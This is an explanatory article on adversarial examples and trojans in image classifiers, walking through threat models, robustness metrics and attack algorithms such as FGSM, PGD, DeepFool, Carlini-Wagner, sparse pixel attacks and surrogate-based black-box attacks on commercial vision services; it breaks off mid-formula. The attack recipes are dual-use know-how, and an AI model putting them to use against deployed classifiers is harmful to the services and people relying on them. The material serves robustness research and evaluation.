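# Adversarial examples and trojans in image classifiers: how they are made and what they show about robustness

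## Image classifiers and the two kinds of attack

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings a computer has adjusted using many labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but people can make them fail on purpose in two main ways. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered within a stated limit so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the correct label has supposedly stayed the same. A trojan, which many papers call a "backdoor", is a hidden rule that someone plants in the classifier before anybody uses it. When a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the classifier outputs the label that the attacker chose.

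Security is the obvious reason to study such failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add that attacks are also a good way to test a system. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a tester who tries a million of them has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but someone who deliberately searches for one may well find it. They also note that even where a network beats humans on ordinary test pictures, an attacker's alterations can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing, far below that of even the least informed person.

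### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which is typical, a classifier is a function C that maps a list x of d numbers to one of L labels, and y is the correct label of x. A neural network computes a score for each label, and C(x) is the label with the highest score.

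Suppose a network with three classes outputs 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The softmax values here are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. The loss is therefore about 0.35 if the picture shows a cat, 1.35 if it shows a dog and 3.35 if it shows a truck.

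The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, often many millions of them. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. A slope of 0.5 means that raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. During training, the computer repeatedly takes a batch of labelled pictures, calculates the gradient, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

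The same calculation, with the weights held fixed, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value in the picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) writes these slopes as ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where J is the loss, θ the weights, x the picture and y its label. An attacker can use them to change the picture so that the loss goes up, whereas training changes the weights to bring the loss down.

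### The test pictures and the size of a change

Two collections of images are the standard tests. The smaller, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists them as unsigned 8-bit integers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

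Early papers often use MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits with 784 numbers each. ImageNet is a far larger database of photographs, which researchers resize before feeding them to a network. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) used images of 227 by 227 pixels for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 224 by 224 for the later networks VGG and GoogLeNet. With three colour values per pixel, a 224 by 224 image contains 150,528 numbers. AlexNet outputs 1,000 scores, one per class.

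Researchers measure the size of an alteration with a norm, a formula that reduces a list of changes to one number. For example, changing a toy picture with four values from (120, 64, 200, 33) to (123, 60, 200, 33) gives the list of changes (3, −4, 0, 0).

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed at all, here 2.

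Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every value in the image, but only slightly. An ℓ0 limit restricts the attacker to a few values, which can change by any amount.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. Papers usually rescale colour values from the 0-to-255 scale to run from 0 to 1, so they write budgets as fractions such as 8/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture at once. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74, compared with 1 for turning a single colour value from fully off to fully on.

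### Threat models and measures of accuracy

A claim that a classifier is "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment can properly refute the claim or any experiment can, because an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another. To refute the claim, an attack must stay within the stated threat model. For example, an attack with ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1 may be useful to know about, but it does not refute a claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes up to 1.5.

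An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ y, where x′ is the altered picture. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label y*, so that C(x′) = y*. Some writers instead use "targeted" for an attack on particular pictures or users.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and can calculate its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to submit pictures and see the scores or just the final label. Some attackers fall in between, for instance knowing the type of network but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay safe even when everyone knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box ones, who have less information, but one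 that withstands only black-box attackers is still vulnerable to attackers who have its weights.

Norm limits are a convenience, and real attackers need not respect them. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one. That seems right, but passing the narrow test is little evidence that a model can withstand cropping or blurring.

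Three measures are common in the literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked pictures that receive the label the attacker wants. Suppose a model classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 9,400 changes the label of half. Clean accuracy is then 94%, robust accuracy 47% and attack success rate 50%. If the attacker had wanted the label "ship" and only 2,000 of the pictures received it, the success rate would be 21%, even if many of the others were also misclassified.

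Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy. Ideally, it would be the share of pictures for which no alteration within the budget causes an error. Trying every alteration is impossible, because at 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, so one CIFAR-10 picture can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² variants. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit, and a better attack may lower it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recommends plotting accuracy against the budget instead of reporting a single point, partly because the model with higher clean accuracy may lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

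### Adversarial examples and trojans side by side

The two attacks can look alike from outside, since both cause a picture with something odd in it to get the wrong label, but the weakness comes from a different source in each.

| | Adversarial example | Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The input, at the time of use | The model before use, through its training data, weights or code; later, an input with the trigger |
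| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training, and again at use |
| Source of the weakness | Ordinary training, with no tampering | The attacker's tampering |
| Who can exploit it | Anyone who can find a suitable alteration and submit the picture | Anyone who knows or discovers the trigger |

According to NIST, backdoor, or trojan, attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. However, the attacker does not need access to the victim's own training process. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who corrupt a pretrained network and release it publicly, hoping others will build it into their products. The network still classifies images without the trigger normally, so testing its accuracy on clean images does not reveal the trojan. In BadNets, an early demonstration, adding the trigger to a stop sign made the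 network classify it as a speed-limit sign.

An attacker can make an adversarial example without tampering with the model or its training data, by searching for inputs that the model misclassifies. The discovery of adversarial examples in image networks was so surprising because even models trained honestly on clean data had these errors.

### How researchers found them

Deliberate evasion of classifiers was a known problem before it became famous in image recognition. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how to get spam past a filter. The filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could bring the total below the spam threshold by misspelling a few heavily weighted words or adding words typical of legitimate mail, while keeping the message readable.

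Nonlinear classifiers seemed for a while as if they might resist attacks better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli's explanation is that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, tried a more suitable attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper reposted in 2017. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score, step by step, towards the "legitimate" side.

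The PDF detectors worked from counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might corrupt the file. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough. An attacker who had no access to the detector's weights, and trained a stand-in on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first looked much tougher, because their score was almost flat in many places and the attack had almost no gradient to follow. Adding a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones made it succeed far more often.

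Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same phenomenon while pursuing a different aim in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change visibly. Instead, optimising over the pixels produced changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples" and found one for every picture they tried on every network they studied. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though none looks altered.

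Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes at causing errors. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Adversarial examples are therefore rare enough that random noise seldom produces one, even though nearly every image has one close to it.

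The alterations also fooled networks they were not made for, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for random noise of similar size. When the alterations were enlarged to 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3% errors. The 43% rate is hard to explain as a quirk of one training run, because the two networks shared no training pictures, though the rates for the smaller alterations were modest and the networks were tiny by later standards.

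### The assumption about the correct label

A changed prediction counts as an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. This is easy to check for a PDF file, which either still carries its malware or does not. The correct label for a photograph is whatever people would say it shows, but researchers usually don't ask anyone, and the scoring program applies the original label to the altered picture. Carlini and colleagues state that the definition assumes small changes do not affect the true class, and Szegedy and colleagues say that imperceptibly small changes do not "normally" alter it.

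Goodfellow and colleagues offer a firmer argument that very small changes should not affect a classifier's output. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range of pixel values, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. But a limit of 8/255 is eight times as large, and at that size the assumption that the change should not matter depends on a judgement about human eyesight, which researchers have since tested on human viewers.

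The assumption fails if the attacker is allowed to change the image enough. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" so that their classifier labelled it "7", with a total change equal to switching about twenty pixels from black to white. When they also made the image more like real sevens, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and "7" was not obviously the wrong answer.

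## Computing a perturbation from the model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's weights can use the gradient to search for a damaging change to a picture, and researchers pose that search in two ways. In one, the attacker fixes a budget and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of changes to the colour values. In the other, the attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

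minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes C(x + δ) = y*. In every case, x + δ must still be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1.

Solving the first form shows whether a picture keeps its label under one particular budget. Solving the second gives the distance from each picture to its closest adversarial example, so one run covers every budget. If that distance is 5/255, the label holds at a budget of 4/255 and can fail at 6/255. For a large network, attacks only approximate the solution to either problem. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, because it finds a lower loss than the true maximum or a larger change than the true minimum.

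### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

A linear classifier is simple enough that a perturbation can be calculated exactly. Suppose one separates cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 pictures using the score w·x + b, which is the sum of a picture's 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant b. A positive score means "cat". Suppose also that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and that a picture of a cat scores 2.

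Adding δ to the picture changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times its change. Each term is independent of the others, so the attacker lowers the score most by moving every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 8/255, the drop is 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.8, which takes the score from 2 to −2.8 and changes the label to "dog". If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, its probability for "cat" falls from 88% to about 6%.

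Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the terms cancel, and the shift in the score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, about 0.087. Reaching the boundary would take a shift of 23 standard deviations. The worst-case shift is about 55 (√3,072) times the typical random one, and for a 224 by 224 colour picture it would be 388 times. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, in general, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε.

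The second form of the problem also has an exact solution for this classifier. The smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the score to zero is 2/‖w‖₁, about 0.013, or 3.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The smallest ℓ2 change is 2/‖w‖₂, about 0.72.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss is nearly so:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

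This has the same shape as the linear score, with the gradient in the place of w. The best change under an ℓ∞ budget therefore follows in the same way, except that the attacker now wants the loss to rise:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues. It needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. It uses only the sign of each slope, so colour values with slopes of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.1 move by +ε, −ε and +ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted version, which subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants.

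In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007 to a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda". The change is too small to see, but the network labelled the result "gibbon". In GoogLeNet's units, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) repeat the exercise on VGG-19 in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, with a budget of 4/255. VGG-19 labels the clean picture "robin" with 98.23% confidence and mislabels the altered one.

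Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how often FGSM causes errors. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives the exact worst-case ℓ∞ change. At ε = 0.25, it raised such a model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is about eight times 8/255, but they argue that people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. At the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

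These are untargeted attacks, and FGSM does much worse when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested targeted attacks on Inception v3, a later network from Google, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Even with ε as large as necessary, FGSM produced a randomly chosen target label for only 2% of the pictures. An iterative version, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each, succeeded for 99%, with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.01.

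### Several steps: projected gradient descent

The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made popular. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the box around the picture, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value.
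2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. Project back into the box: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. Seven steps of 2/255 add up to 14/255, so the attack can reach the edge of the box from most starting points and still change direction on the way.

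A toy example shows why this can beat a single step. Suppose a picture has only two values, the changes to them are u and v, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is u + v − 3uv. At the original picture, u and v are 0 and both slopes are 1. FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1), where the loss is −1, which is worse for the attacker than the original loss of 0. The slopes were correct at the starting point, but the −3uv term makes them negative further along the path to (1, 1).

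PGD with steps of 0.25 from the random start (0.1, 0) first moves to (0.35, 0.25). The slope for v is now negative, so v starts to fall while u keeps rising. After six steps the attack reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 3, the highest value in the box. Without the random start, the attack would begin at (0, 0). Both u and v would rise to 0.25, then to 0.5, and then alternate together between those two values forever, with a loss of about 0.3.

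Real networks show the same effect to a lesser degree. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. It classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also note that when the budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds adversarial examples near those PGD finds, so extra steps matter most when the budget is large.

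Since the loss has many separate peaks, a single run of PGD might stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. The conjecture is based on the networks and pictures they tried, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist. Restarts still strengthened the attack somewhat in their tests, reducing the accuracy of a robust MNIST network at ε = 0.3 from 93.2% with one starting point to 90.4% with 20. PGD can fail more badly on models with gradient masking, whose gradients give it no useful direction.

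### The smallest change: Szegedy's optimisation and DeepFool

FGSM and PGD use whatever budget the attacker sets, even if a much smaller change would do. Szegedy and colleagues had started from the other form of the problem, asking for the smallest ℓ2 change r that gives a picture a chosen label l. The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, because a label either flips or does not and offers no slope to follow. They therefore minimised a sum of two terms:

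c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any label other than l, and the constant c sets the weight of the first relative to the second. If c is too large, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label; if c is too small, the label changes but the picture is altered more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched over c and solved each version with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. L-BFGS would find the true minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but network losses are not convex, so the answer is approximate. On AlexNet the changes averaged about 0.0065 per value, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

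The method is slow, because it solves a whole optimisation problem for every value of c. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replaced it with a series of the exact linear solutions described above. For a two-class classifier with score f, DeepFool replaces f near the current point with a straight-line approximation and jumps to where that approximation equals zero:

r = −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

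Because the real boundary is curved, the jump usually lands slightly off it. The algorithm then makes a new approximation and jumps again, and repeats this until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves the image towards the nearest one. The estimate is the gap in scores divided by the length of the gradient of that gap. For example, if an image scores 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck, and the gradients of the dog and truck gaps have lengths 0.5 and 2, then the dog boundary is about 1.0/0.5 = 2 away and the truck boundary about 3.0/2 = 1.5 away. DeepFool therefore moves the image towards "truck", even though "dog" has the higher score.

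Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three methods on NIN, a CIFAR-10 network, dividing the ℓ2 norm of each change by that of the original image. This ratio averaged 2.3% for DeepFool, 2.4% for the Szegedy method and 12% for FGSM. On a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, the Szegedy method more than 50 seconds and FGSM 0.18 seconds. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes were about 25 times smaller than FGSM's.

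The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is designed to keep changes small in ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2. It also used a single ε for all images with FGSM, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool computed a separate change for each image. The match with the Szegedy method is better evidence that DeepFool's changes are close to minimal, since both methods search for the smallest change but in different ways. However, DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the minimum, and its basic version is untargeted.

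### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to minimising a sum and asked which loss belongs in it. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′) is the list of scores before the softmax function, t is the target label, and κ is a number that the attacker chooses, normally 0. The inner part is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. With the scores from the DeepFool example and the target "truck", f is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3. When κ is 0, f stays at 0 once "truck" has the highest score, and the optimiser can then reduce the sum only by making the change smaller. A higher κ makes the attack continue until the target's score is at least κ above every other score.

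"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven losses on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, always succeeded, but with random targets it needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for a loss based on the margin between the target class's logit and the highest other logit. The same margin calculated from softmax values succeeded only 44% of the time.

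Cross-entropy causes a problem because softmax values hardly change while the network is confident. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth near the original picture and one half near the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough for the optimiser to make progress at the start is therefore about a million times too large later, and it overwhelms the term that keeps the change small. The scores before softmax change at a roughly constant rate between the two pictures, so a single c can work throughout.

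On MNIST, values of c below 0.1 seldom produced the target label, and values above 1 always did but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. In their comparison of losses, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations for one picture, compared with 1 for FGSM and 20 for a typical PGD run. Fewer steps would usually have been enough, because 92% of runs came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps. To keep every colour value valid, the attack writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w without limits. It then rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255. Rounding affects this attack more than FGSM because the changes can be about as small as the rounding itself.

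All this computation produces smaller changes. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack made an average ℓ2 change of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, and their targeted attack reached every label they tried. They estimated that the attack takes 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ℓ2 attacks, but no more than a few minutes per picture.

The advantage is smaller under an ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for the second largest, and the optimiser alternates between reducing one and the other. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold in stages. With random targets on Inception v3, this gave an average change of 0.006, compared with 0.01 for the iterative gradient sign method. But for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the older method found slightly smaller changes, 0.0078 against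 0.0092, despite Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

### Changing only a few pixels

Gradients are least reliable when the attacker may change only a few pixels but can set them to any colour. The attacker must choose both the pixels and their new colours, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. A gradient also predicts the effect of a tiny change, but switching a pixel from black to white is the largest change possible.

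JSMA, an early attack by Papernot and colleagues, chooses pixels greedily. It uses gradients to pick the most promising pair, changes them and repeats. Carlini and Wagner instead start with the whole picture. They run their ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. With random targets on CIFAR-10, their attack changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for JSMA. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because each step would have had to compare about 2³⁶ pairs of pixels.

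*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how poorly gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel in this setting. The attacker wants to push the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, below zero. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other kinds of attack, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel on the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On two of those, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% by predicted reduction in the margin increased the margin on average.

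The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), therefore uses gradients only to propose changes. It starts with k random pixels set to random colours and swaps some of them for others at each step. GRS favours new pixels with a better predicted effect, but only loosely, because the gradient ranks them poorly. It follows the gradient more closely when choosing which pixels to remove, because predictions were more accurate for pixels already in use. Each colour channel of a new pixel is set to fully on or fully off, depending on the sign of the gradient. GRS then runs the network on the new picture and keeps the swap only if the correct label's lead has shrunk. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again.

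The usual test for such attacks is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks that counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of sparse PGD, which follows the gradient and accepts every step. The third, Sparse-RS, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the networks compared, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

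| Network and number of pixels | Better sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to ℓ∞ changes (Gowal), 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to ℓ2 changes (Sehwag), 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sTRADES), 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
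| ImageNet, robust to ℓ∞ changes (XCiT), 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main settings, and stronger by a statistically significant margin in 8. It needs the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per picture, while the ensemble needs up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three ensemble members run in full.

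GRS is strong mostly because it checks each swap against the true loss. When it accepted every swap, as sparse PGD does, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on the CIFAR-10 networks tested. A simplified model in the paper suggests why. In the model, 50 of 1,024 pixels are useful, the attacker may change 20, and changing 10 useful ones is enough to change the label. Random search that keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps on average, while blind search that accepts every swap succeeds at most about once in 70 million.

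Running GRS and the ensemble together gives a tighter estimate of robust accuracy than running either alone, because on the CIFAR-10 networks GRS broke 455 pictures that the ensemble missed and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. The sTRADES result is partly unexplained. On that network the gradient's predictions about single pixels were, if anything, slightly misleading, yet GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing its gradient-based choices made it weaker.

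## Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Most of the attacks described so far need the target's weights, which the owner of a commercial service keeps private. Costa, Roxo and colleagues (2023) note in *How Deep Learning Sees the World* that in almost all real settings the attacker has neither the training data nor the network's design, and that queries are usually limited or expensive. The attacker's two main options are to compute a perturbation on a different model and rely on transfer, or to submit many pictures to the target and work out from its answers how to change them.

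### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

A transfer attack has three steps.

1. Obtain a surrogate model, either by downloading a public network that does a similar job or by training one.
2. Attack the surrogate with a gradient method such as FGSM or PGD.
3. Submit the altered picture to the target.

An attacker with no training data can still train a surrogate by using the target to label pictures, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They submitted a small set of pictures, recorded the labels and trained a surrogate on them. They then made a new picture from each old one by moving every pixel value by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the slope of the surrogate's output for that picture's label. The surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels for the new pictures help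 to locate its boundaries. The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

Their first target was a classifier trained by MetaMind, an online service, on 50,000 MNIST digits that they uploaded. The service returned a network with 94.97% accuracy and no details of its design. A surrogate that started from 150 other digits reached only 81.20% accuracy, but when they used FGSM with ε = 0.3 on the surrogate to alter digits, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. A surrogate that started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered with it, so the attack can work even when the surrogate is not a good classifier.

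Services from Amazon and Google did no better. They misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of altered digits, respectively, in attacks that used a simple logistic-regression surrogate and 800 queries.

These numbers come from easy conditions. The pictures were handwritten digits, ε was more than nine times 8/255, and the researchers had supplied the targets' training data, although the attack did not use it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked a more realistic target, Google Cloud Vision. It contrasts this service, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data, with the Google service in the earlier test, which customers train on their own data.

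Copying the target also becomes more expensive as models grow. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that only a handful of companies could train a surrogate to mimic GPT-3. But an attacker may be able to use a public network trained for a related purpose instead.

Attacking through a surrogate can work better than using the target's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 as a defence, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time using a surrogate's. The training had masked the network's gradients without removing its adversarial examples.

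### Public networks as surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from images of digits to ImageNet. They downloaded three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. They attacked one network at a time and tested the altered images on the other four.

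Untargeted attacks transferred well, cutting accuracy on the other networks to between 5% and 39%, depending on the pair. But the changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, that figure cannot exceed 8. When Liu and colleagues kept the root-mean-square size below 2, the pictures still fooled the surrogate but did not transfer well.

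Targeted attacks rarely transferred. The surrogate gave the chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the pictures, and making larger changes to the pictures did not help.

To see why untargeted attacks often transfer between networks, Liu and colleagues plotted the label that each of five networks gave to every point on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. The region with the correct label had nearly the same edge in all five networks. An untargeted attack only has to cross that edge, so a change that crosses it in one network often crosses it in the others.

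A targeted attack has to move the image into a region beyond the edge that has the target label, and those regions differ between networks. Just past the edge along the gradient, the three ResNets all gave the label "orange", but further out even they disagreed. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on the plane, so moving within it could not reach most targets. This may also explain why FGSM, which can move only along one line, produced so few of the target labels in Carlini and Wagner's test.

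The plot also suggests why small changes fail to transfer. VGG-16's correct region had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked. An adversarial example inside that hole is close to the original photograph, but it fools only VGG-16.

### What raises transfer

All the usual ways to improve transfer make the perturbation depend less on the details of one surrogate. The most direct is to attack several at once. For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' softmax values and minimised

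−log(α₁J₁(x′)ₜ + … + αₖJₖ(x′)ₜ)

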